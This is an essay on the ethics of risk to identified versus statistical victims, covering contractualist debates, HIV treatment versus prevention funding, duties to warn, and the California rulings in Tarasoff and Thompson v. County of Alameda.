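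Frick accepts that individual claims don't settle every case. If rescuing one trapped miner now meant that about twenty of a thousand other miners would die later, the ex ante view would still favour the rescue. Frick concedes that this "goes too far" and that other moral principles must then give weight to the larger loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much if its defenders can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer, and that ex post contractualists could do the same. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, takes the milder view that ex ante contractualism identifies considerations any ethics of risk should include, though it may not supply a complete one.

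### Deciding with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. In their example, a stranger, Teresa, can stop two boys, Adam and Bill, from going blind by choosing one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, giving each a life worth 0.8 on a scale where a life with full sight is worth 1. The second would restore one boy's sight completely and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of full sight with the second medicine, so its expected value for each is 0.825, and the ex ante Pareto principle favours it.

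Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which boy would do worse, she should give both the equal medicine. She already knows that one of them will do worse, and whether it is Adam or Bill, full information would lead her to the equal medicine. They argue that when every possible answer to a question would lead to the same choice, a rational person should make that choice without waiting for the answer. Guardians acting for the two boys might both agree to the gamble, but only because neither knew which boy would lose.

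The argument works against Frick with little change. Full information about the risky vaccine would be a list of about a thousand names. Frick agrees that if the authorities knew the victims, they should choose the safe vaccine, whatever names were on the list. They therefore seem not to need the list to make that choice. This is probably the hardest objection for Frick to answer, because it relies on Frick's own verdict.

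But the argument may prove too much. Full information would also include the names of everyone who will die on the roads next year, and a contractualist with that list would find it very hard to give the people on it a justification for driving. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve limit their argument differently, excluding cases where only one person's interests are at stake or where everyone's outcomes rise and fall together.

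Whether a gamble is in everyone's interest can also depend on how one describes the people. Steuwer imagines a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other has disease Y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which. A treatment that greatly helps a patient with X and does some harm to a patient with Y may be a good bet for both Deborah and Eric, even though it is certain to be bad for the patient with Y. According to *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, the principle isn't completely defined until someone settles how to pick people out.

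### Victims chosen by lot

If all that matters is each person's prospects beforehand, the ex ante view might seem to allow lethal medical experiments. Suppose a disease will kill one person in a hundred, and researchers could find a cure by performing fatal experiments on one person in a thousand. If a lottery picks the subjects, the programme cuts everyone's risk of death from 1% to 0.1%, so before the draw it is in everybody's interest.

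In reply, Frick proposes the Decomposition Test, which requires each act in a programme to be justifiable to each person at the time, even if the whole programme was a good bet at the start. After the draw, the researchers would be killing particular people to spare each of the others a 1% risk, and they couldn't justify that to the people they were killing. The risky vaccine passes because it has no such stage. When a nurse injects a child, the injection is still, as far as anyone knows, the best thing for that child.

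The philosopher Frances Kamm's ambulance cases suggest that many people already think this way. They would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for each pedestrian it killed. But they would not let the city forbid drivers from braking for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay from braking would kill the five patients inside the ambulance.

If we judge by stages, the verdict depends heavily on when information arrives. Imagine two risky vaccines, each of which will fail a different, unknown thousand children. The authorities have no reason to prefer either, so they pick one. Then they learn the names of the children it will fail. Rüger argues that switching would be wrong, since it would only sacrifice another thousand children whose names happen to be unknown. An ex ante contractualist, however, seems to have to switch.

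The view could also give people a reason to avoid finding out who will die. Frick partly answers this with the case of a vaccine whose victims doctors could identify only with a very expensive test. Giving that vaccine is justifiable because there are limits to what anyone must spend on learning about each child. This excuse would not apply if the test were free, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that Teresa should obtain any information she can get at no cost. So the authorities would not be justified in acting like the participants in the charity experiments who declined to press a free button.

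### Doomed or unlucky

Steuwer agrees with Frick about discounting but thinks it should depend on whether the victim is already determined, not on what people know. The Californian with the genetic predisposition is a particular person, and the government could address an apology to "the Californian with the predisposition" and mean that person alone. Nobody yet fits the description "whoever the wheel will hit". Steuwer calls the person with the gene doomed and the wheel's victim luckless, and would discount only the claims of the luckless because only they had a real chance of escape.

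Anatol Rapoport told a story, which he could not vouch for, about an Allied air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived. Someone proposed loading half the planes with extra bombs in place of the fuel for the return flight. Half the pilots would certainly die and the others would be safe, which would reduce each pilot's risk of death from 75% to 50%. The base rejected the plan. In Steuwer's variation, all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes have the extra bombs. As far as anyone can tell, the plan still improves every pilot's chances, so Frick's view may permit it. Steuwer thinks it is just as objectionable as before, because half the pilots are doomed whether or not anyone knows who they are.

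The three views give different weights to the claim of a child who will die from the risky vaccine:

| View | The vaccine fails at random | It fails 1,000 children with a gene nobody can trace | It fails 1,000 known children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick's ex ante view | 0.1% | 0.1% | Full |
| Steuwer's ex ante view | 0.1% | Full | Full |
| Ex post view | Full | Full | Full |

Steuwer's view also gives a partial answer to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve. If the vaccine fails at random, even someone who knew everything about the children couldn't predict which of them it would fail to protect, so the families' agreement to the gamble doesn't depend on ignorance.

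One objection is that if the laws of physics fix every event in advance, every victim is doomed. Steuwer replies that chance matters at the level at which people make decisions. Someone about to toss a coin can't choose the exact force that would produce heads, so heads has a real chance of one half. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the one half only measures ignorance. On this account, most people killed on the roads are luckless, but people who die of an allergic reaction are doomed. Frick had already rejected the distinction between real chance and ignorance as morally irrelevant. Steuwer accepts that a vaccine's acceptability can depend on whether a gene or a random mutation makes it fail, though this seems strange when parents have the same information and the same number of children die.

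### A product that will kill someone

Consider a firm that sells a painkiller to ten million people and knows from its own data that the drug will kill about ten of them. Each customer's risk is one in a million.

On the ex post view, the firm has to weigh a death against other people's headaches, and death is worse, so it should stop selling the drug. The same reasoning would remove many ordinary medicines from the shops. Discounting the death by the chance that there will be any victim helps only small sellers. If a thousand separate firms each sold the drug to 10,000 people, each could say there was a 99% chance that none of its customers would die, but a regulator would have good reason to ignore that defence.

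On Frick's view, the firm may sell the drug if it is a good bet for each person exposed to the risk. The firm's profits don't count toward this condition because they don't benefit the customer. The condition is also harder to meet when the danger reaches outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life and dies when debris falls from a passing plane. Jeb could have objected to air travel in advance, since he gained nothing from it. One reply is that he still benefits from a general freedom to do things that put others at slight risk.

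A company that is permitted to sell a risky drug may still have to warn its customers. For someone with fifty years left to live, a one in a million risk of death shortens expected life by about 26 minutes. Reading a warning takes a few seconds, so if it lets customers avoid the danger, for instance by not taking the drug with alcohol, each of them has an adequate claim to it. That claim looks weak, however, against the claim of an owner whom the warning would ruin. If we compare the owner with each customer separately, the loss of a business outweighs the loss of some minutes of expected life, much as Z's pneumonia outweighed each worker's 1% risk.

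A contractualist can answer that a firm that conceals the danger also deprives customers of information they could use to protect themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a city that has to remove hazardous waste. If officials warn people to stay indoors, some will climb the barriers out of curiosity and damage their lungs. If officials work in secret, fewer people will be hurt, but those people will have had no chance to protect themselves. The philosopher Rahul Kumar calls the warning "the only morally defensible choice", partly because everyone has reason not to want officials to hide important information from them. Customers have a similar reason to object to a firm's silence. This claim doesn't need discounting, because the firm is certain to withhold the information from every customer, whoever later dies.

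On Steuwer's view, the firm should ask how the drug kills. If it kills people with a particular gene, it is already settled which ten customers will die, and the firm should give their claims the same weight as if it knew their names. If the deaths come from an unpredictable reaction that could happen to anyone, the firm may discount the claims.

The ex ante view is least helpful after the deaths. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view cannot support the conclusion that victims of socially useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the sale was justifiable to every customer beforehand, it is unclear what complaint the bereaved families have. The ex post view avoids this problem because it counts the harm that actually happened.

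The firm's position also changes if it learns who is at risk. Suppose a doctor tells the firm that a particular patient has early signs of the fatal reaction and is still taking the drug. The firm now faces a new decision by Frick's test, and it can't defend silence by saying that the drug was a good bet for that patient last year.

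## Treating the sick or preventing illness: who is owed protection when the victim is unknown?

Health ministries face a less tidy version of the vaccine choice whenever they divide a fixed budget between people who are ill now and people who may fall ill later. The best-known dispute is over HIV in Africa. Antiretroviral drugs control the virus but don't cure it, so a ministry that starts treating a patient commits to paying for the rest of that patient's life. In 2009 Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that a limited budget does more good when spent on prevention, because it saves more lives. They thought it made no moral difference that doctors know who the patients are but not who would otherwise become infected. They wrote that statistical lives saved are "just as real as identified lives saved".

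Johann Frick disagreed with those who favour prevention in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* (2015). Żuradzki summarises the disagreement in *The normative significance of identifiability* (2018). Defenders of treatment accept that prevention might save more people overall, but they think prioritising it would be unfair to those who are sick now. For Frick, one reason to give the sick priority is that they are identified, though there may be other reasons.

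The practice under dispute is older than HIV. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen called it the "rule of rescue". People feel bound to save an identifiable person who is about to die, with little regard for cost. Jonsen was describing how people behave, and he worried that it made medical technology hard to judge by its costs and benefits. His rule combines identification with imminent danger, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes the moral difference.

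Suppose a ministry can either treat 1,000 patients who would otherwise die, or prevent 1,500 fatal infections among a million healthy residents. Brock and Wikler would compare 1,500 lives with 1,000 and choose prevention. On Frick's view, the strength of a person's claim depends on the risk they face before the outcome is known. Each patient faces almost certain death, while each healthy resident faces a 0.15% risk, so the patients have much stronger claims.

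### How many more lives?

Frick conceded in the case of the trapped miners that a much larger loss of life can outweigh the strongest individual claim, so the dispute is partly about how much larger the loss must be.

Załuski (2018), in *The Moral Status of Helping and the Identified Victim Effect*, distinguishes three strengths of preference for identified victims. A person with a weak preference chooses them only when the numbers are equal. Someone with a moderate preference still chooses them when slightly more statistical victims could be helped, and someone with a strong preference does so however large the difference. Załuski finds the strong version too arbitrary to accept but sees nothing wrong with the other two when private donors give their own money. On this account, helping is either optional or what Kant called an imperfect duty, which leaves people free to decide when and how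 to fulfil it. It would be odd to blame a donor for choosing the wrong recipient if nobody could have blamed the same donor for giving nothing.

The philosophers Joe Horton and Theron Pummer disagree, arguing that someone who is willing to help should do it in the best way, even if giving nothing would have been permissible. But this dispute matters little for the HIV budget. A ministry spends public money and exists partly to help, so it can't defend its choice as personal generosity. Załuski accepts that the utilitarian view may be the right one for public institutions.

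### What else is true of the patients

Besides being identified, patients with AIDS are very ill and may die soon, and many have a doctor who has promised to look after them. Antiretroviral drugs can treat these patients and can also protect healthy people from infection. In *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, Macklin and Cowan (2012) conclude that when there aren't enough drugs for the sick, it would be unethical to watch patients with treatable AIDS get worse and die so that the drugs could go to prevention.

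That conclusion may depend more on the patients' illness than on anyone's knowledge of who they are. Suppose an anonymous blood survey shows that 1,000 people in a district have advanced AIDS, but nobody has found them yet. They are as ill as the patients in the clinic. A ministry might sensibly begin with the patients it can reach, but it is hard to believe that the others have a weaker claim to treatment. Frick's view seems to imply that their claim is weaker, at least if finding them would be expensive, because as far as the ministry knows, each resident has only a small chance of being among the 1,000. Steuwer's version avoids this result by giving full weight to people whose fate is already settled.

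Some people who work with patients reject the choice between treatment and prevention. Responding to cost-effectiveness studies from 2002, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that treatment strengthens prevention, that the premature deaths of millions of infected people would damage whole societies, and that neither prices nor resources were fixed. A trial of couples in which only one partner had HIV later supported part of this argument. Its first results, which appeared in 2011, showed that early treatment greatly reduced transmission.

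These points change the figures, perhaps greatly. If treating 1,000 patients also prevents 600 infections, treatment is the better choice in the example above by Brock and Wikler's own standard. But the moral question remains whenever a ministry calculates correctly and still finds that prevention would save more people.

### Daniels: one large risk or many small ones

Norman Daniels's *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* is more cautious, concluding that reasonable people can disagree about whether to favour identified victims. Żuradzki explains the main consideration in favour of doing so with a story about five women. If nobody acts, Alice will die, and so will one of her four friends, though nobody knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or the friend who would have died, but not both, so one woman will die in either case.

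Daniels thinks we have an additional reason to save Alice because the risk is concentrated on her. She is certain to die without help, while each friend has a 75% chance of surviving without it. If there were a hundred friends, each with a 1% risk, Daniels would see an even stronger reason to save Alice. The argument applies even if none of the women knows about the danger, so it doesn't depend on how frightened anyone is.

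On the other side, a natural view is that living matters and a chance of living has no value of its own. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that a woman who dies is not much better off for having had a good chance of survival, and that a woman who lives is not much worse off for having had a poor one. Ben Saunders defends the opposite view, arguing that almost everybody would rather have some chance than none. Both seem to have a point, which tends to support Daniels's modest conclusion but leaves a ministry without an answer. Daniels has argued elsewhere that health authorities should settle such disagreements through fair and public procedures, which seems sensible for a yearly budget but less so for an emergency.

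If the aim is to distribute chances fairly, saving Alice outright isn't quite right either, because it gives her a 100% chance of survival and each of her friends 75%. A lottery with a four in five chance of saving Alice and a one in five chance of saving the friend would give all five women an 80% chance. With a hundred friends, the fair lottery would save Alice 100 times out of 101. Daniels's reason therefore grows stronger as the risk to the others spreads out, but it supports weighting the odds towards Alice, not ignoring everyone else.

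Żuradzki's main objection uses a different case, in which Anthony and four other men will die unless somebody helps. A rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four, but cannot know beforehand which of the four it would be. Saving Anthony leaves the others with no chance, while the alternative gives each of them a 25% chance. If chances of survival are a good to be shared out, it seems fairer to give some chance to each of four men than to give certainty to one. Daniels's principle then favours the unidentified victim, although Żuradzki takes it to be meant to favour the identified one.

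This is a good objection to the view that identification matters in itself, but it is less effective against the view that concentrated risk matters. Alice had a special claim because she was in much greater danger than her friends. Anthony is in no more danger than the other men, so Daniels could accept that Anthony has no special claim. An HIV patient without drugs is in Alice's position, so Daniels gives the ministry some reason to prefer treatment, and that reason would be just as good if the patients were anonymous.

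### When there is no fact about who would have died

People can be ignorant of a victim's identity in different ways, and Żuradzki complains that both philosophers and psychologists have run them together.

| Level | What a decision-maker can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Who it is, before deciding | A patient already in the clinic |
| Identifiable afterwards | Who it is, once the harm has happened | A child who dies because a vaccine failed at random |
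| Unidentifiable | Never who it is, although there is a fact about it | A child with an untraceable gene, whom the safe vaccine saved |
| Statistical in the strict sense | Nothing, because there is no fact about who it is | Someone who is alive because of a mass vaccination |

The ordinary term "statistical victim" covers the last three rows. Żuradzki knew of no experiment that had distinguished between these levels, so nobody can say whether people respond differently to them.

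The last row needs some explanation. Suppose a city vaccinates everyone against flu and, judging by earlier winters, prevents about fifty deaths. Who would have died without the vaccine depends on who would have sat next to whom on the bus, and on countless other chance events that never took place. There may be no fact about who those fifty people are, so even someone who knew everything that actually happened could not identify them. This view is at least reasonable, though one could insist that some particular fifty people would have died. The same could be true of medicines that many people take to lower their blood pressure.

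Hare (2012) takes up the moral side of this problem in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*. The paper begins with wrongs that have a definite victim, such as feeding someone contaminated meat or ignoring someone's SOS. Failing to give to charity often has no identifiable victim. Hare has described the paper as being about whether people who don't give can console themselves with the thought that no person is worse off as a result.

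Suppose a donor decides not to pay for mosquito nets in a region with malaria. The nets would have slightly reduced the risk to each of many thousands of children, and on average one fewer child would have died. The children who die that year can be identified, but it may not be true of any particular child that the donor's nets would have saved them. If so, each of the thousands of children missed only a small benefit because of the donor's decision.

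Hare thinks this difference has some moral weight, based on two principles that Żuradzki sets out. The first is that, other things being equal, it is better to do something very good for one person than something fairly good for each of four. The second is that, when an action must harm somebody, it is better to do something fairly bad to each of four people than something very bad to one.

Rescuing Alice is very good for her. Rescuing the endangered friend raises each friend's chance of survival from 75% to 100%, which is fairly good for all four. If there is no fact about which friend would have died, the rescue isn't very good for any of them. Hare's principles therefore favour rescuing Alice. They also favour rescuing Anthony, since leaving him to die would be very bad for him, while leaving the other four would mean that each loses only a 25% chance of survival. So two philosophers who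 both defend some preference for identified victims would give opposite advice about Anthony.

If there is a fact about which friend would have died, but nobody can discover it, Hare's extra reason disappears, because one friend would receive a very large benefit without knowing it. Żuradzki finds this arbitrary. The same doubt applies to Steuwer's view, which also makes duties depend on whether a gene or chance determines who the victims are.

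Hare's conclusion is also much weaker than the rule of rescue. It applies only when other things are equal, and Hare accepts that the obligation to help two statistical people is stronger than the obligation to help one identified person. This is close to what Załuski calls the weak preference, which is a way of breaking ties. A prevention programme that saved twice as many people as treatment would take priority, and Żuradzki concludes that the principles have little practical use.

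Even if no particular child can complain of having died for lack of the donor's nets, that is therefore little consolation to the donor, because every child in the region could complain of having faced a higher risk. Hare takes obligations to such people seriously enough to let two of them outweigh an identified patient.

### Does it matter who knows?

Żuradzki's objections to Frick concern knowledge of who the victim is. In Small and Loewenstein's experiments, a victim counted as identified if somebody had already drawn a number. A decision-maker learns hardly more from a surname or a genotype than from a number, and Żuradzki sees no reason why such information should affect who gets help. Perhaps real identification requires contact, such as looking into a person's eyes, or knowing something of their history. That might matter between friends, but it would be a strange basis for a ministry's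 budget. Hare writes in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that it matters "whether you know who is who", and Żuradzki rejects this too, particularly for public officials.

Non-utilitarians can share these doubts. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that enough fairly serious harms can outweigh a very serious one, but that no number of trivial harms can. Francis still thinks the ex ante view gives implausible priority to identified victims, and that we should sometimes protect many people from a small risk of serious harm even if a few others will then certainly suffer the same harm.

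But a ministry that agreed with Żuradzki would still not know which vaccine to choose, because there are at least two ways to disregard identification, and here they lead to opposite choices. Officials could act as if they knew the names of everyone who was going to die, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve recommend, and would then always choose the safe vaccine. Or they could act as if they knew nobody's name and choose whatever gave each child the best prospects. The economist John Harsanyi defended a view of this sort, and officials who followed it would always choose the risky vaccine, even when doctors knew which thousand children would die. Brock and Wikler's claim that all lives have equal worth doesn't settle the matter by itself, because people who accept it can still disagree about whether to add lives up.

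Żuradzki seems right that merely knowing who someone is can't matter much morally. The strongest arguments for favoring identified victims rely on something that often accompanies identification, such as a much higher risk or an illness that has already begun.

In practice, Frick's view may also reward people for not finding out who is at risk, a worry Żuradzki shares. A ministry that gives priority to patients it has identified can reduce the number of priority claims by closing testing centres. Frick's excuse about expensive tests covers a ministry that can't afford more of them, but not one that closes a centre to avoid paying for treatment. The two may look the same from the outside, since both will cite cost.

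Researchers can also be tempted to avoid learning who is at risk. Żuradzki mentions the debate over whether scientists who happen to notice a health problem in a study participant must tell that person, even if this interrupts the study. Someone running a large brain-scan study could avoid the question by making sure that nobody checked the scans for signs of disease. A rule that gave unknown victims the same weight as known ones would make this pointless, because not knowing who was ill would no longer weaken anyone's claim.

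### Why priority for the sick doesn't excuse silence

The disputes about HIV all involve two groups who need the same money. A warning usually involves no such competition. Suppose a ministry learns that it has handed out a faulty batch of condoms to 100,000 people, and expects about ten additional infections. Even officials who put identified patients first in every budget could announce this on the radio without taking treatment from any patient. They would face some embarrassment and perhaps a week of anger in parliament, but a principle about whom to help first has no bearing on that, because the officials are not patients competing for treatment.

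Załuski argues that, on every reasonable moral theory, urgent help is a duty when someone can save a life with little sacrifice and few others or none could do it. There is also a duty, on this view, to save as many people as possible, so it would be wrong to save fewer because they were identified. The only person who knows of a danger is often in this position. Załuski has a definite rescue in mind, while a warning offers only a chance of preventing harm. But when giving a warning requires almost no sacrifice, even a modest chance of saving someone seems enough to make it a duty.

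The most serious reply is that Frick's view makes the claims of unknown victims smaller in absolute terms, as well as ranking claims. The warner's own interests can then outweigh them, as the painkiller firm owner's claim outweighed each customer's. An employee could use the same argument to justify silence. Suppose a technician discovers that a product exposes each of a million people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. About a hundred people will die if nobody speaks, but the technician may lose a job, a profession and a home, which is more than any one user stands to lose in expectation. The same comparison would require the technician to speak if the product were certain to kill one particular user.

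So a preference for identified victims can weaken the duty to warn when speaking up requires a large sacrifice and the danger is spread thinly across many people. To avoid excusing silence about a hundred deaths, someone who holds Frick's view has to let the number of victims count here, as Frick is prepared to do in extreme cases. Hare's tie-breaker avoids this problem because it leaves the combined claims of many statistical people strong. The argument also doesn't help the technician's employer much. An employer who sells a dangerous product without a warning is exposing people to harm, and Załuski points out that even moralities which treat helping as optional treat not harming others as a strict duty. The technician can also sometimes reduce the sacrifice by telling an inspector in confidence.

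A different reply is that warnings do compete with rescues. A nurse with a free hour might use it to telephone one patient whose test results look dangerous, or to write a notice for everyone taking the same drug. Calling the patient first seems right, because the danger is concentrated and immediate, and doing so only postpones the notice. But in a busy clinic there will be another urgent patient every hour, so the notice may never go out. Following the rule of rescue could then leave a duty to warn unmet, even though no one decided that the warning didn't matter. The obvious remedy is for the clinic to assign someone to write notices and protect the time for it.

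Warnings can also hurt people. If a ministry announces that an antiretroviral drug has a rare and dangerous side effect, some patients will stop taking it and may die of AIDS. Those patients are unknown in advance, as are the people the side effect would have killed. Officials then have to compare two groups of statistical victims, so a preference for identified people doesn't help them decide.

### Is each hearer entitled to know?

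All of the painkiller firm's customers could object to its silence, no matter who later died, which may let us avoid the problem of the unknown victim. By the same reasoning, the ministry owes each of the 100,000 people with faulty condoms the truth about their own risk, and its officials can't console themselves as Hare's donor does.

Information about a small risk may be worth very little. If knowing about a danger is useful only because it lets someone avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection, then the claim to know seems no stronger than the claim to be free of that risk. By staying silent, the ministry certainly deprives each person of the information, but the loss to each is small. Announcing every danger of that size would also use up people's attention.

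But this reply assumes that the warner knows each person's risk, and often the warner knows only the average. Suppose a drug kills one user in a million, and all the victims come from the one user in a thousand who has a particular kidney disease. The risk for those users is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the average. The company may not know which of its customers have the disease, but many of those customers know they have it. A warning that mentions kidney disease lets them recognise that they are at risk. It does what a blood test would do for the ministry, at almost no cost, so the company can't excuse its silence by saying it didn't know who was at risk when it could easily have let them find out.

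This seems to be the best argument for treating a public warning as something each hearer has a claim to. It also counts against measuring claims only by what the warner knows, because the people at risk may know more. The argument is weaker if the danger is the same for everyone, since no hearer then knows more about their own risk than the warner does. Hearers may still want to decide for themselves whether the risk is worth taking, and hiding it takes that decision away from them. It is less clear how much this should count against a heavy burden on the warner, especially if most hearers would have carried on as before.

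The argument is weakest when the people in danger can't act on a warning themselves. A five-year-old can't act on one, but a parent could, even though the parent isn't the one at risk. The parent's claim to be warned then depends on the child's claim to protection, so anything that weakens the child's claim also weakens the parent's.

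## Thompson v. County of Alameda: a threat against an unnamed child

Courts have had to decide whether parents are entitled to a warning about a danger to a child whom nobody could have named beforehand. The leading California ruling, Thompson v. County of Alameda, built on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, in which the victim was easy to identify.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Tatiana Tarasoff's parents claimed in their lawsuit that the hospital could readily have identified the girl as their daughter. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's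 superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to commit him. Nobody warned Tarasoff's parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

In *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her. Under the common law, people usually have no duty to control someone else's behavior or to warn those it endangers, but courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. Poddar was the therapists' patient, and the majority thought this was enough, even though Tarasoff was not. Other courts had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about an infectious disease. The judges dismissed the claim against the campus police because they had no special relationship with either Poddar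 or Tarasoff. Whether a company has such a relationship with its users may also matter in lawsuits against AI firms, such as those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The therapists' duty was to take reasonable care to protect the victim, and a warning was only one way to do that. When the court first decided the case in 1974, it imposed a duty to warn. *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock, Vari and colleagues, 2006) explains that the American Psychiatric Association then asked for a rehearing, which the court rarely grants. The 1976 ruling replaced the duty to warn with a duty to protect, which a therapist might also fulfil by telling the police or taking some other reasonable step.

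Psychiatrists had also argued that they could not reliably predict violence and were more often wrong than right. The majority accepted that prediction was difficult, but thought that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save. The therapists argued that they should have to warn only when they knew who the victim was, but the majority refused to make this a fixed rule. It wrote that a therapist might not have to question a patient or investigate, but that sometimes "a moment's reflection" would show whom the patient meant. The 1976 opinion used the phrase "readily identifiable" in describing what Tarasoff's parents alleged, and four years later, in Thompson, the court treated it as a condition of liability.

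### A child in the neighbourhood

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a threat that could have referred to any of several children. Alameda County had held James F., a juvenile offender, for 18 months. According to the complaint, the county knew that he was likely to attack young children if released, and that he had said he would kill a young child living in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county still sent him on temporary leave to his mother's home in the city of Piedmont, and didn't tell her, the police or any local parents about the threat. Within 24 hours, he killed Jonathan Thompson, a child who lived a few doors away, in her garage.

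No jury heard the case. The county argued that Jonathan's parents would have no legal claim even if all their allegations were true, so the judges had to assume they were. Five of the seven judges sided with the county. They held that state law protected it from being sued over its decision to release James, its choice of his mother as custodian and the amount of supervision it gave her. That left the question of whether the county should have warned somebody, which the majority called the "most troublesome" part of the case.

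Justice Richardson wrote the opinion in the county's favour, and Justice Tobriner dissented. Both had been in the majority in 1976, when Tobriner wrote the opinion, and they disagreed partly about what that case had decided.

Richardson wrote that officials who release an offender may be liable for failing to warn a "named or readily identifiable victim or group of victims" if a warning could reach them effectively. Jonathan did not qualify because he belonged to "a large amorphous public group of potential targets". Richardson contrasted Jonathan's case with *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), in which the state had placed a violent youth in a foster home without telling the foster mother about his history. The youth attacked her, and the court allowed her to sue because the state had put her in particular in danger.

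Neither Poddar nor James had named anyone, but Poddar's description fitted only one person, while James's fitted every young child near his mother's house. James may already have chosen Jonathan, or he may have attacked the first child he met. The court would have ruled the same way in either case, but on Steuwer's view Jonathan's claim would have its full weight if James had already chosen him.

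### What a general warning would achieve

The majority's main practical objection is that there would be too many warnings. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and many of them later violated their probation. Richardson wrote that if officials announced the release of every offender with a violent history who had ever made a general threat, the number of warnings would make each one nearly useless.

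If officials notified fifty households about every one of those 315,000 people, they would have to send almost 16 million notices, and few families would read them all. Jonathan's parents had asked for much less. They said the county should have warned parents in the "immediate vicinity" about a person who had just threatened to kill a local child. The opinion gives no figure for how many offenders make such threats. If one in a thousand did, notifying fifty households each time would take about 16,000 notices statewide, and most families would never receive one.

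A better argument for the majority is that a narrow duty to warn might expand. Officials who can be sued for failing to warn, but rarely for warning unnecessarily, have a reason to warn about anyone who has ever said something alarming. Warnings about people like James could then be overlooked among those about people who had once lost their temper in a cell. Clear rules about which threats count might prevent this, but a court deciding one case at a time is not well placed to write them.

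Richardson also thought a warning would change little because people already lock their doors, avoid dark streets and tell their children to beware of strangers. This seems right about vague warnings, but these precautions guard against strangers. A boy who has learned not to talk to strangers might still walk into a neighbour's garage with the neighbour's teenage son. Parents who knew about James's threat could have taken more specific precautions, such as keeping their children indoors or away from one house during his leave.

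Another objection was that warnings would take too much staff time. California's probation departments had 18,331 workers, including clerical staff, and more than a quarter of them were part-timers or volunteers. With about 17 probationers per worker, they could not have visited every family near every released offender. But as with dilution, the burden depends on how many releases require a warning, and for a single release like James's, staff would have had to visit a few dozen homes.

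Warning the police would have taken much less time, but the majority doubted that it would protect anyone. The police had no legal duty to act on a warning, and effective protection might have required officers to visit every home or follow James all day. The majority also noted that the legislature required people convicted of certain sex crimes to register with the police but had created no similar rule for other released offenders. Legislatures can create reporting duties, as California's did for some AI companies in 2025, and a court may reasonably hesitate to create one itself.

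The majority also worried about the people the county released. If everyone in the street hears that a young man is dangerous, he may find it harder to get a job, make friends or stay out of trouble. Officials who had to issue such warnings might also release fewer people. This harm is real, and much of it would fall on people who were never going to hurt anyone. It also grows with the number of people who hear the warning, which gives officials a reason to prefer warning one person in confidence to warning a whole street.

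### Ninety-five killers and 4,995 harmless people

To show how often predictions of violence are wrong, the majority quoted a calculation from a student's article on the Tarasoff case. Suppose one person in a thousand will kill, and a test correctly classifies 95% of those who will kill and 95% of those who won't. If 100,000 people take the test, the results are as follows:

| Test result | Will kill | Will not kill | Total |
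|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Harmless | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The test finds 95 of the 100 killers, but it also labels 5% of the 99,900 harmless people as dangerous. Only 95 of the 5,090 people it labels dangerous, about 1.9%, will kill. There are so many false alarms because harmless people vastly outnumber killers. This is known as the base-rate problem, and it affects even a very good test when the condition being tested for is rare enough.

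The student used these figures to argue against locking people up. Confining 5,090 people would mean detaining about 53 harmless people for every killer (the article says 54), and few would defend that. But a warning is a far smaller burden than detention. Someone who tests as dangerous has a 1.9% chance of killing, about nineteen times the average of 0.1%. Suppose such a person moves into a street with twenty young children, and any victim would be one of those children. Each child then faces a risk of roughly 1 in 1,070. That risk would not justify prison, but most parents would want to know about it, and it would justify keeping a child indoors for a weekend.

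The example's starting rate of one in a thousand is also too low for James's case, because it applies to a whole population about whom nothing else is known. James had made a specific threat, and according to the complaint the county already thought he was likely to become violent if released. Nobody knows the true rate for people with a record like his, and the 1976 majority had noted that patients carry out few of the threats they make in therapy. But if one in ten would kill, the same test would label 14,000 out of 100,000 as dangerous and be right about 9,500 of them, or 68%.

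Tobriner objected that the case had nothing to do with detaining people, and that the court had already rejected this argument in 1976. If predictions of violence were too unreliable to justify a warning, the therapists would have had no duty to protect Tarasoff either. Tobriner doubted that the other judges believed this. There would be just as many false alarms in the table if all 5,090 people had named a victim, so the example gives no reason to distinguish known victims from unknown ones.

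### Tobriner's dissent

Tobriner, with Justice Mosk concurring, thought the majority had asked the wrong question. He argued that the county's custody of James created a special relationship, and with it a duty to use reasonable care to protect anyone James might foreseeably harm. James had threatened an unnamed young child in the neighbourhood. Jonathan fit that description, so in Tobriner's view his death was foreseeable even though nobody could have identified him beforehand.

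On this view, whether the victim can be identified affects only what the county must do. If officials know who is in danger, warning that person may be enough. If they don't, they may have to do something else, but they still have a duty to take care.

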